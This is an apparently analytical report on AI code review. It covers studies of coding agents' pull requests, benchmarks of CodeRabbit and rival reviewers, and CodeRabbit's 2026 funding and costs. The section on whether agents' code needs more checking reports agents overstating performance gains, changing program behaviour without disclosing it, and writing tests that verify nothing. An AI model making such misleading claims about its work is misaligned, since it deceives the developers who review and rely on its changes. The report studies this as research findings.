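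Agents' and people's pull requests differ more in who takes part in the review. Averaging across projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that the person responsible for the pull request was the only person in the discussion for 40.1% of agents' merged pull requests and 21.5% of people's. For an agent's pull request, that person is typically the developer who set the agent to work. Somebody else joined the discussion on about 25% of agents' pull requests and 48% of people's.

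Whether this means less oversight depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the developer who gave it the task is an independent reader, and about 65% of agents' pull requests had at least one independent reader, compared with 48% of people's. If the agent is only a tool, that developer is checking their own work, and independent review has fallen by half. Agarwal and colleagues consider both views defensible. The first has some merit when the goal is catching bugs, since the developer didn't write the code and may notice what the agent overlooked. The second is more accurate when the goal is spreading knowledge of the code through a team, because only one person has looked at it.

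AI reviewers already do a large part of this work, on code written by people as well as by agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,616 pull requests by agents and 5,574 by people in the same well-known repositories. Among the pull requests that received any review, AI was the only reviewer for 57.6% of those by agents and 52.9% of those by people.

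Human involvement was also more equal than the headline suggests. A person helped review about 30% of all agdents' pull requests and 31% of all people's, counting those that got no review. But among reviewed pull requests, humans alone reviewed 25.2% of people's and only 8.1% of agents'.

About 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed style check, compared with fewer than 2% on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues grouped all comments that weren't instructions to an agent or another automated system together, so their categories don't distinguish a detailed criticism of the design from "thanks".

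The share of agents' pull requests that go unreviewed depends heavily on which repositories are counted. In Duma and colleagues' full set of 33,596 pull requests by agents, 61% got no review. In the repositories that also had pull requests by people, where a fair comparison is possible, 29% of the agents' pull requests got no review, compared with 35% of people's.

Reviewers approve agents' pull requests less often than people's. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,059 pull requests by agents, almost all by one called Devin, with 953 by people, all from five busy projects in the first half of 2025. Somebody other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. In a separate sample of changes meant to make software faster, the figures were 24% and 41%.

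Projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the people's, but approval explains only part of that gap. About 95% of approved pull requests were merged, whether an agent or a person wrote them. Among people's pull requests with no recorded approval, 61% were still merged, mostly because the people who wrote them had permission to merge their own work. At Airbyte, which makes tools for moving data, the project merged 152 of 162 human pull requests, though other people had approved only 17.

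A case from crewAI, a project for building AI agents, suggests that the author's identity can matter more than the code. The coding agent Devin opened a pull request to delete two lines of duplicate text. An AI review arrived within two minutes, but no person approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed the same deletion. A colleague approved it in seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

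That case does show a shortage of attention, mainly because somebody had to decide that the agent's proposal deserved a look. Reading two deleted lines takes little time. In the same project, 220 of Devin's 283 pull requests received the automated review, and on 162 of those 220 it was the only comment from anyone other than Devin.

All these studies rely on GitHub's records, which don't show whether a developer read an agent's code in an editor before opening the pull request, or whether the person who clicked "approve" read it at all. The studies also cover public projects, while CodeRabbit earns its money from companies' private code, where rules may require a second person's approval and colleagues can ask about a change in a meeting.

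### Does agents' code need more checking?

Agents could make more work for reviewers even if they wrote code as well as people do. If the number of merged changes quadruples and the share with bugs stays the same, four times as many changes will have bugs. People also usually understand the code they write, but if an agent writes code that nobody reads, there may be no one who understands it.

Qi and colleagues tested 30 merged changes in which an agent had tried to make a program faster, measuring the old and new versions under the same conditions. Eighteen of the changes delivered the improvement, 3 delivered less than the agent had claimed, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

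They then generated new tests to check whether the programs still behaved the same way. In 14 of the 30, the agent had changed the program's behaviour in a way its description didn't mention, and in 10 of those the new version failed or gave a different result on inputs it was supposed to handle. After one change to a rate limiter, which blocks visitors who send too many requests, a blocked visitor could get back in once more than 1,024 visitors were active. Another change introduced a faster search method that missed an entry if the data had been added in descending order.

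The agents' own tests were little help in checking their changes. Qi and colleagues could run the tests on the old code in 28 cases. In 17 of these, the tests passed on the old code too, so they couldn't have shown that the change achieved anything. A developer who saw passing tests on the pull request would have learned almost nothing about whether the program was faster.

These results are bad, but they don't show that agents are worse than people, because Qi and colleagues didn't put human changes through the same test. People also find performance work hard. In a 2016 study that Qi and colleagues cite, 16% of 98 JavaScript optimisations made the program slower on at least one JavaScript engine. The sample of 30 changes is also small, and includes only those that came with a test and were practical to rerun. Coding agents have also improved a great deal since 2025.

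The more direct comparisons are mixed. One study that Qi and colleagues cite found that agents described how they had validated a performance change in 45.7% of pull requests, compared with 63.6% for people. Another found that projects rejected AI-written pull requests more often for incomplete work and inadequate testing. But Qi and colleagues found that agents changed tests in 37% of their performance fixes, while an earlier study of human fixes in other projects found 15%. Agents may well produce more material that suggests a change was checked without checking it more thoroughly.

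Gill told Hoffman that an agent's code, read in isolation, is better than what most humans would write, and that AI already does line-by-line review better than people. The problem, he said, is how a change affects the code around it. An agent focuses on its assigned task, and may ignore the project's conventions or leave behind a second, half-forgotten code path. He therefore thinks human reviewers should spend their time on architecture.

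The first half of this looks too generous to the agents Qi and colleagues studied. The faulty search and the leaky rate limiter were mistakes in ordinary logic, not architecture, and somebody reading the changed function closely might have found them. Gill sells a product that does line-by-line review, so he has an interest in persuading customers that people can stop doing it.

His worry about the wider codebase has better support. Qi and colleagues judged that 46% of the agents' performance fixes involved coordinated changes across related parts of a program, compared with 27% in the earlier study of human fixes. The agents typically made a small edit in each of several files. A reviewer who reads the files one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them and miss that the edits as a whole are unnecessary.

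That was the case with a change to GitButler, a program for managing versions of code. The program was looking up each user's name and email address again for every branch on the screen. GitHub's Copilot agent added a component that stored them for 30 seconds, and connected it to four other files. The change added 175 lines, deleted 13 and came with a test of whether the component stored a name. But GitButler already had a system for storing the results of such lookups. A maintainer pointed this out and closed the pull request within 90 minutes.

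## How useful AI review comments have proved: studies published in 2026

An AI reviewer can shorten a team's review queue only if its comments are worth reading. It also has to find most of the bugs, because people who rely on it will read less of the code themselves. Studies published in 2026 tested how useful the comments were and how many bugs the reviewers found, but seldom both in the same study.

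### How developers answered CodeRabbit

The most detailed evidence on CodeRabbit comes from Lin and colleagues, of the University of Melbourne and Monash University. They collected developers' replies to its comments on public GitHub projects from its release in September 2023 to the end of September 2025. To exclude projects that had only tried the tool, they kept those where developers had addressed CodeRabbit by name in more than 20 pull requests. They also filtered by programming language and licence, which left 239 projects. CodeRabbit attached 332,693 comments to lines of code in those projects, and developers replied to 31,073 of them, in 10,191 pull requests.

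| Developer's response | Comments | Share of all replies | Share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 11,297 | 36.4% | |
| Discussed with a colleague | 2,276 | 7.3% | |
| Rejected | 17,500 | 56.3% | |
| – false positive | 7,570 | 24.4% | 43.3% |
| – intended trade-off | 4,141 | 13.3% | 23.7% |
| – personal preference | 3,204 | 10.3% | 18.3% |
| – outside the scope of the change | 1,763 | 5.7% | 10.0% |
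| – already done or already known | 822 | 2.6% | 4.7% |

Developers often accepted a comment with a short reply, such as "fixed in new commit". They could also accept one by opening a separate pull request or filing an issue for later. One comment that Lin and colleagues cite as useful suggested renaming a test from `testGetApplication_success` to `testGetOrders_success`, because the code it tested now did something else. Users would not have noticed the old name, but it could have misled programmers reading the file.

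In one rejected comment, marked "Critical", CodeRabbit warned that a program that loads a long list one page at a time would request pages forever, because the line that decides whether to fetch another page ignores the current page number. The developer replied that the program can load another page only if the server reports that one exists. Lin and colleagues relied on the developer's word, as they did throughout the study, and counted the comment as a false positive.

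Many rejected comments were correct. In one, CodeRabbit recommended adding error handling to a new function, and the developer answered that the team didn't want it while the program was still a prototype. About 60% of the comments were either accepted or technically sound but rejected because of trade-offs or preferences. About a quarter reported a problem that didn't exist.

Lin and colleagues also studied what caused the false positives. In 43.4% of them, CodeRabbit had misread the code under review. For example, it warned that a function used two names the file never imported, when the developer had already deleted the function. Another 43.0% came from misunderstanding how the whole system was meant to work, and only 10.3% from overlooking code in another file. The 10.3% figure may be low because CodeRabbit copies and maps the entire project before it starts. The 43.4% figure is hard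 to reconcile with Gill's claim that AI already does line-by-line review better than people.

CodeRabbit comments on the things programmers say they want from review. About 43% of its comments concerned functional defects (features that are missing or don't work properly), while Bacchelli and Bird found that only 14% of human comments at Microsoft were about defects of any kind. Developers accepted 36.2% of CodeRabbit's functional-defect comments (nearly 4,900) and rejected 35.8% as invalid, so for each one they accepted, they read roughly one that was wrong, redundant or irrelevant. Its maintainability comments were less often invalid (25.1%), but developers more often rejected them because they preferred their own approach or had deliberately taken a shortcut (31.6%).

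### What the replies leave out

All these percentages describe the 9% of comments that got a reply. Developers who agree with a comment can fix the code without replying, while those who disagree have a reason to reply, since CodeRabbit can store the reply and stop repeating the advice. That would make the rejection rate too high. But developers also ignore comments they consider worthless, which would make it too low. The replies alone don't show which effect is larger.

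The labels add some error. Lin and colleagues sorted 297 comments by hand, about 1% of the total, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 label the other 30,776. On the hand-sorted comments, the model's labels agreed with theirs at a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is decent agreement, but the instructions favored rejection. GPT-5.1 had to label a reply a rejection unless the developer agreed with the comment, planned to act on it or tagged another person. A developer who only asked CodeRabbit to explain the comment would count as having rejected it, and the model would then have to pick one of the five reasons for the rejection.

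The 56.3% acceptance rate is also an average over two years, during which acceptance rose by about half a percentage point a month, or roughly 12.5 points in all. Invalid suggestions also made up a shrinking share of rejections. CodeRabbit kept switching to newer models, which probably explains part of the improvement, although the mix of projects may have changed too. The data end more than a year before December 2026, so the current reviewer has very likely done better than the average.

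### Predicting which comments developers will reject

If developers reject comments for predictable reasons, software could hold those comments back. Lin and colleagues trained small language models on the 30,776 labelled comments and tested them on the 297 that people had sorted. The best model had 4 billion parameters, so it takes little compute to run, and its only inputs were the comment and the diff.

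Two measures describe such a filter. Precision is the share of the comments it flags that developers really did reject, and recall is the share of all rejected comments that it flags. The best filter had a precision of 68% and a recall of 87%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.68 × 0.87 / (0.68 + 0.87) ≈ 0.76

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, but 76% is less impressive than it looks. A filter that flagged every comment would have a recall of 100%. If developers rejected 56.3% of the test comments, as they did in the full dataset, its precision would be 56.3% and its F1 would be 72%.

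Out of 100 comments, developers would reject 56 and accept or discuss the other 44. The best filter would remove 49 of the 56 that developers would reject, along with 23 of the 44 useful ones. Developers would then see 28 comments, 21 of them useful, which raises the useful share from 44% to 75%. But the filter would also remove more than half of the useful comments.

GPT-5.1, a bigger model that wasn't trained on past replies, caught at most 15% of the rejected comments. Whether a developer will want a comment depends on facts about the project and the team that often appear in neither the comment nor the diff. CodeRabbit's own verification agent can search the rest of the project, so it may filter comments better, but it costs more to run.

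### Pull requests that only bots reviewed

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) examined what happened to pull requests after review. They used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents had opened on GitHub, and compared those with comments only from automated reviewers to those with comments only from people. To keep the groups comparable, they looked at pull requests with comments but no formal approval or request for changes.

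| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only bots | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Projects merged between 61% and 68% of the pull requests that both bots and human reviewers had commented on. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that bots can't effectively replace human reviewers, and that noisy comments contribute substantially to pull requests being abandoned.

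The merge rates don't support the second conclusion. A bot comments on any pull request it receives, while people usually comment on changes that seem worth some effort, so unwanted pull requests end up in the bot-only group however good the bot's comments are. For example, no person approved Devin's two-line deletion in crewAI, but a developer's identical change was accepted within minutes.

A fair test would turn the bot on for a randomly chosen half of the pull requests and compare the two halves. Even then, merging more pull requests wouldn't necessarily be better, since a good reviewer would have stopped some of the faulty performance changes that Qi and colleagues tested.

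Chowdhury and colleagues then measured what share of the bots' comments were "signal", meaning that they used words associated with serious matters such as crashes, security flaws or architectural problems. In 59 of the 98 bot-only pull requests that people had closed without merging, signal made up 30% or less of the comments.

But they didn't calculate the ratio for the 127 bot-only pull requests that people merged. If the comments on those pull requests were just as noisy, noise doesn't explain why the others failed.

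The word list can also miss useful comments. "This function accepts expired tokens" describes a serious security flaw without using the word "security" or "vulnerability". Two researchers checked the comments that matched a keyword, which should have removed most of the false matches, but that check can't recover useful comments that matched no keyword. GitHub's security scanner, the most common bot in the sample, commented on 36 of the 98 and averaged only 28% signal. Some of its comments were probably minor, but such a low score for a tool built to report security flaws suggests that the word list missed many useful comments.

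### How many bugs AI reviewers miss

Replies and merges don't measure the bugs that no reviewer mentioned. To count those, a tester needs code with known bugs. Bug coverage, also called recall, is the share of the known bugs that a reviewer finds.

CodeRabbit runs such a test when a major new model comes out. In September 2026, its employees Thorelli and Al-Hossami compared three models in *GPT-6 Astra in code review*, counting a bug as found only if the model described it in a way a developer could act on. They also reported results for a harder set of reviews in which the bug involved more than one file.

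| Model | Coverage, all bugs | Coverage, cross-file bugs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 61.3% | 57.1% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 47.6% |
| Anthropic's Opus 5 | 50.2% | 42.9% |

Thorelli and Al-Hossami put Astra's lead on cross-file bugs at 20% over Sol and 33% over Opus 5. They didn't give the number of bugs, but the percentages match 12, 10 and 9 out of 21. A multiple of 21, such as 42, would also fit, but if there were 21 bugs, Astra's lead over Sol was only two. With 21 bugs, a score of 57.1% is compatible with true coverage of about 37% to 76%.

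The test may contain fewer than 21 separate bugs. According to CodeRabbit's *Claude Opus 5 review* (2026), the company ran each configuration three times in July, on about 100 known bugs from open-source projects, and averaged the results. If it did the same in September, the 21 could be seven bugs tested three times each. Thorelli and Al-Hossami call the result early and directional, and a team would want firmer evidence before switching to a model that costs 2.5 times as much for the same amount of text.

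The score also depends heavily on the test. Flores and Vijay (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra*, reported that Sol caught 69 of 99 known bugs (69.7%) in July. In September it caught 59.0%. That drop of more than ten points is several times the gap between Sol and Astra. CodeRabbit advises against comparing its reports closely, because it has changed the bugs, the prompts and the judging method from one report to another.

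The most relevant score for customers is that of the mix of models CodeRabbit had in production. In June CodeRabbit reported that this mix caught 66 of 105 known bugs, and in July it averaged 61.1%, so it missed nearly four bugs in ten in both tests. A clean report from CodeRabbit therefore doesn't prove that the code is sound. CodeRabbit didn't give human reviewers the same bugs, so these tests can't show whether a person would have missed more.

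### Catching more bugs means more false alarms

A reviewer can raise its coverage by reporting everything that looks slightly suspicious, but most of its comments will then be a waste of time. Flores and Vijay give enough detail to compare this trade-off in Sol and in Terra, a cheaper model in the same family. Precision, the share of a reviewer's comments that are worth keeping, was 31.6% for Sol and 35.7% for Terra.

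| | Sol | Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Known bugs caught | 69 of 99 | 53 of 101 |
| Known bugs missed | 30 | 48 |
| Comments written | 231 | 143 |
| Comments worth keeping | about 73 | about 51 |
| Other comments | about 158 | about 92 |

After adjustment for the slightly different number of bugs, Sol wrote about four more unwanted comments than Terra for each additional bug it caught. If a developer needs three minutes to dismiss a comment, catching each extra bug takes about 12 minutes of the developer's time. That is worth the time if the bug would have let a thief log in with an old token, but not if it would have caused a slightly confusing error message. The two models' F1 scores are only about a percentage point apart, so they don't help a team choose between the models.

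This calculation assumes that developers keep reading every comment. If the extra noise led them to skip a random quarter of Sol's comments, they would see reports of only about 52% of the known bugs, the same share that Terra catches with far fewer comments. Gill has said that the early product lost customers because of noisy comments, so this is a real risk for CodeRabbit.

CodeRabbit prefers to start with too many comments. Flores and Vijay reason that the product can remove a weak comment later but can't recover a bug that no model noticed. The 231 comments were Sol's raw output, so customers would see fewer. The design is sensible, but the experiment by Lin and colleagues showed that filters remove some useful comments and keep some weak ones.

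Some false alarms remain after CodeRabbit's filtering. In the July test of Opus 5, the production mix had a precision of 35.2% after verification and the removal of duplicates. Opus 5 at its highest effort setting had a precision of 39.3%, but it caught 55.2% of the bugs, compared with 61.1% for the production mix. It also produced about four times as many nitpicks, which CodeRabbit left out of that precision figure.

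These precision figures probably understate how useful the comments were. In the July test, CodeRabbit counted a comment as a hit only if it found the bug the testers had in mind, so a comment about another real bug lowered precision.

### Tests by outsiders

CodeRabbit chose the bugs and wrote the rules for all of those tests, and it sells the product being tested. In 2026, three other groups built benchmarks that don't rely on a company's tests of its own reviewer.

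*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI reviewers find the problems that human reviewers raised on real pull requests. Most of the researchers work at universities in Singapore and China, and one works at SonarSource, which sells static analysis tools. They had a language model turn each human comment into an automated test that fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed. An AI reviewer then commented on the original pull request, a coding agent revised the code by following those comments, and the researchers ran the tests. If a test passed, the AI reviewer had presumably pointed out the same problem as the human reviewer.

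The final set has 234 such tests from 184 pull requests. With Claude Code as the reviewer, the revised code passed 32.1% of them. The pass rate was 24.8% with Devin, 23.1% with the open-source PR-Agent and 20.1% with OpenAI's Codex. Together, the four covered 41.5%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test CodeRabbit.

The method guarantees the 100% score that the researchers report for people, because every test came from a human comment and they kept only the tests that the coding agent could pass with that comment's help. In addition, 82% of the tests inspect the text of the code rather than run it, so a reviewer who spots the right problem but proposes a different fix can fail. At PostHog, which makes software for analysing how people use a product, a human reviewer objected to a field that held at most 200 characters and asked for a type with no limit. Claude Code also flagged the limit but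 suggested raising or documenting it, and the revised code failed the test.

Zhang and colleagues read 92 of the AI reviewers' comments, on six pull requests, and judged 77 (84%) useful, so the low scores don't mean that the comments were bad. The sample is tiny, though, and "useful" included any valid improvement, however small. The AI reviewers seem to have noticed mostly different things from the human reviewers, so a team that replaced its human reviewers would probably lose many of the comments it used to get, even if the new ones were good.

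In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started instead with bugs that reviewers had missed and users had reported in open-source projects. The researchers work at Nutanix, which bought Gill's first startup. They identified the lines that each fix removed and traced them back to the pull request that had introduced them. They used a language model to discard bugs that no reviewer could reasonably have noticed at the time. This left 584 cases, 174 of which they checked by hand.

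Pereira and colleagues sorted a reviewer's comments into hits on the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise. This solves the problem with CodeRabbit's precision figures, because a valid comment about something else no longer counts as a mistake. They then compared a model that read the diff once with one they told to go back and look for bugs it had missed. The second found more bugs but also produced more noise. They used two OpenAI models with simple instructions rather than a commercial reviewer, so the pattern isn't specific to CodeRabbit's design.

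The research lab Martian comes closest to measuring CodeRabbit in ordinary use. Its Code Review Bench follows public pull requests and checks whether the code later changed as an AI reviewer had suggested, so it also covers comments that nobody replied to. Its precision score is the share of suggestions that match a later change, and its recall score is the share of fixes made after review that the reviewer had suggested.

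CodeRabbit publicised the results of Martian's AI code review benchmark in March, when it ranked first among ten tools. The ranking covered nearly 300,000 pull requests that CodeRabbit had reviewed in January and February, according to *CodeRabbit tops the first independent AI code review benchmark* (Bansal, 2026). Its competitor Greptile publicised the results in July, when Greptile ranked first and CodeRabbit fifth, according to *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark* (Butler, 2026).

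| CodeRabbit's results | January–February 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 49.2% | 64.9% |
| Recall | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| F1 | 51.2% | 57.5% |
| Rank | 1st | 5th |

CodeRabbit lost its lead even though its F1 score rose. In July it still had the highest recall of the top five, at 51.6% to Greptile's 50.6%, but Greptile's precision was 76.2%. All five were within about three points on recall, so they differed mostly in how many of their suggestions developers ignored. Bansal had written in March that CodeRabbit would rather flag a real bug that a developer dismisses than miss one, but the main drawback of that policy is comments about things that aren't bugs.

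Martian also runs an offline test, in which every tool reviews the same 50 pull requests and is scored against a list of known bugs. CodeRabbit had a lower F1 there, but Bansal objects that the list was incomplete and that the test therefore counted some real bugs as false positives. Qodo, another competitor, points out that Greptile and Augment drew on the same 50 pull requests for their own tests. Agreement between those rankings is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

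Even the lower precision figure, 49.2%, is far above what earlier research found for AI reviewers. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a large analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from AI reviewers. The 49.2% figure is also above the 36.4% acceptance rate in the replies that Lin and colleagues studied. The measures differ, but the gap is consistent with both an improving product and developers tending to fix problems without replying when they agree.

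Martian's recall leaves out bugs that nobody noticed, so it doesn't measure the share of all bugs that a tool finds. Its precision may also become harder to interpret as coding agents take over responding to review comments, because an agent that applies every suggestion makes pointless ones look good.

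## August 2026: the $143 million round and what the $1.5 billion price implies

### Who invested, and why

On 12 August 2026, CodeRabbit announced a $143 million Series C led by Atomico and Smash Capital. Atomico partner Luca Eisenstecken is joining the board. In its press release, CodeRabbit (2026) named five other new investors: BMW i Ventures, Datadog, Hirtle Callaghan, SineWave Ventures and Scenic Management. Six earlier backers invested again, including CRV and Scale Venture Partners, which had led the Series A and Series B. According to SiliconANGLE's *CodeRabbit bags $143M to help companies get a grip* (2026), senior executives from Apple and Amazon also invested as individuals.

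Eisenstecken's case rests on independence, because he expects companies to need software that can check code regardless of which model wrote it. Gill gave Hoffman a more practical version of the argument. Programmers choose coding agents largely by taste, and the same person may use Codex one week and Claude Code the next. A company that lets them choose can still send all their code through one review tool.

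That is a good reason to want a reviewer that works with every agent, even if its maker also sells agents, as CodeRabbit now does.

Brad Twohig of Smash Capital stressed security. He wants a system that can reason about a whole codebase, verify that a threat is real and send the fix back to developers. CodeRabbit released such a product with the announcement. Srivastava, who covered the round for Reuters, noted that more capable AI models also enable more sophisticated attacks, which pushes companies to examine more of their code.

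Scale Venture Partners had earlier described CodeRabbit as "poised to run away with the market". Martian's July ranking doesn't support that as a claim about quality, though a company can lead in sales without having the best-rated product. Gill told Hoffman that many venture investors worry that AI model companies will win every market built on their models. He thinks CodeRabbit can compete because its software around those models gives customers the best performance for the price.

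Some of CodeRabbit's investors are also customers. BMW uses the product, and its venture fund has now bought shares. Nvidia is also a customer, and its venture arm joined the Series B, though CodeRabbit didn't name it among the Series C investors. BMW's fund can ask BMW's engineers whether the product works, so its investment is a slightly better sign than an outsider's. But a customer that owns shares has an extra reason to keep paying, so its subscription is slightly weaker evidence of demand. CodeRabbit has more than 17,000 customers, so this matters only if BMW or Nvidia is a very large account.

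### What the money is for

CodeRabbit plans to spend the money on research, product development and expansion abroad. It has opened an office in Moorgate, London, and employs 50 people across London and the EU. The Next Web reports that it will double that number, while in its press release CodeRabbit promises only to "double down" on Europe. Japan and other Asian markets come next, and The Next Web names Singapore among them. CodeRabbit already has users in Japan. Gill told Hoffman, perhaps with some exaggeration, that unknown Japanese companies once made up half of its customers.

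Much of the money will probably go to salespeople. Gill said that for a long time most revenue came from teams that signed up on the website on their own, and that CodeRabbit has since hired sales engineers and account executives to win larger companies. The engineering team has grown much less, because AI now lets it finish features before the marketing staff can explain them. But CodeRabbit still needs people to find the manager who controls a customer's budget and persuade them to buy.

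CodeRabbit will also spend more than $10 million over 12 months to keep its reviewer and agents free for open-source projects. It counts about 150,000 such projects, so this comes to roughly $67 each. The free reviews bring in paying customers. Gill said most buyers first hear of CodeRabbit from developers in their own company, many of whom have tried it on an open-source project.

### How much of the company the investors bought

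The $1.5 billion includes the $143 million. If CodeRabbit issued new shares for the whole amount, the investors in the round bought about 9.5% of the company:

143 / 1,500 ≈ 0.095

The pre-money valuation was then $1,357 million.

The $1.5 billion valuation is 2.7 times the $550 million valuation of the Series B eleven months earlier. The Series B investors' shares gained slightly less, because $143 million of the increase is new cash. Without that cash, the valuation is $1,357 million, about 2.5 times the Series B figure. The gain per share would be smaller still if CodeRabbit had also set aside more shares for employees between the rounds.

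CodeRabbit reported $88 million in total funding after its Series B, so the $143 million Series C brings the total to about $231 million. More than 60% of that came from this round.

These calculations treat every share as equally valuable. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to be repaid first if the company is sold cheaply, so an employee's common share is typically worth less than theirs. CodeRabbit hasn't said what rights came with the new shares.

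### How much revenue CodeRabbit has

CodeRabbit announced that its revenue had grown more than fivefold in a year but, as The Next Web pointed out, didn't say from what base. Judging the price therefore means relying on two outside figures for ARR.

Sacra estimates that ARR reached $40 million in April 2026, which would make the valuation about 37 times ARR. Hoffman, introducing Gill on his podcast in August, put ARR at over $50 million, which would make the valuation less than 30 times ARR. Hoffman's fund had invested in every earlier round and was about to invest in this one, so he had access to good information and a reason to present the company well. Gill didn't correct him and later spoke of the company growing from "10 to 50", so the figure probably matches the company's own.

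| | ARR | Customers | ARR per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | over $15 million | over 8,000 | about $1,900 |
| April 2026 | $40 million | 15,000 | about $2,700 |
| August 2026 | over $50 million | over 17,000 | about $2,900 |

The April customer count may not be exactly comparable to the other two, because CodeRabbit counted engineering teams when it gave that figure in its announcement of an agent for the messaging service Slack.

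The claim of fivefold growth agrees well with Hoffman's figure if the starting point is the summer of 2025, as it would be for annual growth reported in August 2026. Sacra puts ARR at $5 million in April 2025 and $15 million in September. Steady growth between those dates would be about 25% a month, giving ARR of around $10 million in July and $12 million in August. Five times those amounts is $50 million to $60 million. Starting from the $15 million in the table would instead give $75 million, 50% more than Hoffman's figure.

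"More than fivefold" is only a minimum, but CodeRabbit would probably have said so if its revenue had grown sixfold. Its ARR in August was therefore most likely between $50 million and about $70 million, which would put the $1.5 billion price at between 21 and 30 times ARR.

The Series B multiple was about 37, so investors probably paid somewhat less for each dollar of ARR in 2026 than in 2025. On these figures, revenue growth explains the whole rise in the valuation. The lower 2026 multiple depends on Hoffman's figure, because at Sacra's $40 million the two multiples are about the same.

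Judging by the table, growth has also slowed. ARR grew by about 15% a month between September and April, and at that pace it would have reached $70 million by August. Growing from $40 million in April to $50 million in August takes less than 6% a month, although the actual figure behind "over $50 million" could be higher and Sacra's April estimate could be too high. Customer growth fell from about 9% a month up to April to about 3% a month after that.

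CodeRabbit reported two million reviews a week in April and "more than 2 million" in August. These are round numbers, so reviews may have grown somewhat. But agents were opening several times as many pull requests on GitHub by September as in March, and CodeRabbit's published figures show little of that increase between April and August.

Between September 2025 and August 2026, CodeRabbit's number of customers roughly doubled, and ARR per customer rose by about half. The new salespeople may have contributed. The average customer still pays only $2,900 a year, enough for about ten developers on the cheapest paid plan.

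CodeRabbit has about 250 employees and $50 million of ARR, or $200,000 per employee. That has to cover salaries, model fees, rented computers and advertising, which has included filling a whole Amtrak station in New York with ads. The company is probably losing money, as most startups do at this stage, but it doesn't publish accounts.

### What a review earns and what it costs

Two million reviews a week is 104 million a year. Dividing $50 million by that number gives about 48 cents per review.

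The average includes free reviews for open-source projects, so each paid review brings in more. If half of all reviews were free, each paid one would bring in about 96 cents. A single pull request can also need several reviews. Under the rules for its paid plans, CodeRabbit counts a new review each time it automatically checks newly added commits, and it may count its weekly total the same way.

Customers, however, pay a fixed price for each developer who opens pull requests, not for each review. The Essentials plan, formerly called Pro, costs $24 a month on an annual contract or $30 month to month. Team, formerly Pro+, costs $48 or $60 and adds features such as writing tests and resolving conflicting changes. A new plan, Advanced, costs $90 and includes continuous security review of pull requests. Large companies negotiate prices for the Enterprise plan, which lets them run the software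 on their own machines.

CodeRabbit's costs, by contrast, rise with every review. Model makers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Thorelli and Al-Hossami calculated what an example task with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost with different models at public prices.

| OpenAI model | Cost of the example task | Tasks that $24 would pay for | Tasks that $48 would pay for |
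|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.032 | 750 | 1,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $0.32 | 75 | 150 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.60 | 40 | 80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.50 | 16 | 32 |

If every review were like this task and used Astra, a developer on the Essentials plan would use up the subscription fee after 16 reviews, less than one per working day. Even with Sol, each review would cost more than the 48 cents that the average review brings in. The task is only an illustration, because a real review involves several models and many requests of different sizes, and CodeRabbit may get discounts and can reuse some input at a lower price.

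The large gap between Luna and Astra explains why CodeRabbit sends easy work to cheap models. Suppose it used Luna for 80% of these tasks and Astra for the hardest 20%. The average cost would be:

0.8 × $0.032 + 0.2 × $1.50 ≈ $0.33

That is less than a quarter of the cost of using Astra for everything and leaves 15 cents out of every 48 for other expenses. If only 10% of tasks needed Astra, the average cost would fall to about 18 cents, leaving 30. Almost all the spending goes on the hard tasks, so profit depends heavily on how many changes the system classes as hard. If it classes too many as easy, it saves money but misses more bugs.

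CodeRabbit therefore starts each review by deciding how complex the change is. *Teaching NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to route code reviews* (Lau and Flores, 2026) describes how the company trained a small Nvidia model to make that decision. The model assigns tags that describe the change's complexity, and a separate program turns them into settings for the review.

Lau and Flores first used a stronger model to label code changes from public repositories, and trained the small Nvidia model to imitate nearly 10,000 of its answers. They then gave the Nvidia model 910 more examples and rewarded answers that followed CodeRabbit's routing policy. The experiment took less than three hours and cost under $100. On 1,000 test cases, the Nvidia model chose the same route as the reference answers 80.7% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the OpenAI model. Its estimated cost for all 1,000 decisions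 was $1.16, compared with $2.34 for the OpenAI model.

The direct saving would be about $120,000 a year over 104 million reviews, or roughly 0.25% of ARR. This estimate assumes that the rented chip is always in use, and Lau and Flores had not yet tested the model on live traffic when they published the result in August.

Better routing decisions could save far more. Sending one easy task to Astra instead of Luna costs nearly $1.47, over a thousand times what the small model saves on each decision. The test doesn't show how many such mistakes the router avoids, because in some cases where it disagreed with the reference answers, it will have sent hard changes to cheap models instead. The reference answers also came from another model, which may be wrong.

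CodeRabbit also divides the work within a single review. For customers who run the software on their own machines, it has used another small Nvidia model to collect and summarise context before larger models from OpenAI and Anthropic look for bugs. Collecting context means reading a lot of text, so using a cheap model saves the most money there.

CodeRabbit can still lose money on its busiest users because it charges a flat price. The Essentials plan allows each developer five reviews an hour. A developer whose agents used the full allowance for eight hours a day would get about 840 reviews a month. If each were like the example task, they would cost CodeRabbit more than $500 with Sol, and $27 even with Luna, while the subscription brings in $24. CodeRabbit limits these losses by gradually spacing out reviews for any developer whose recent use is at or above the 95th percentile.

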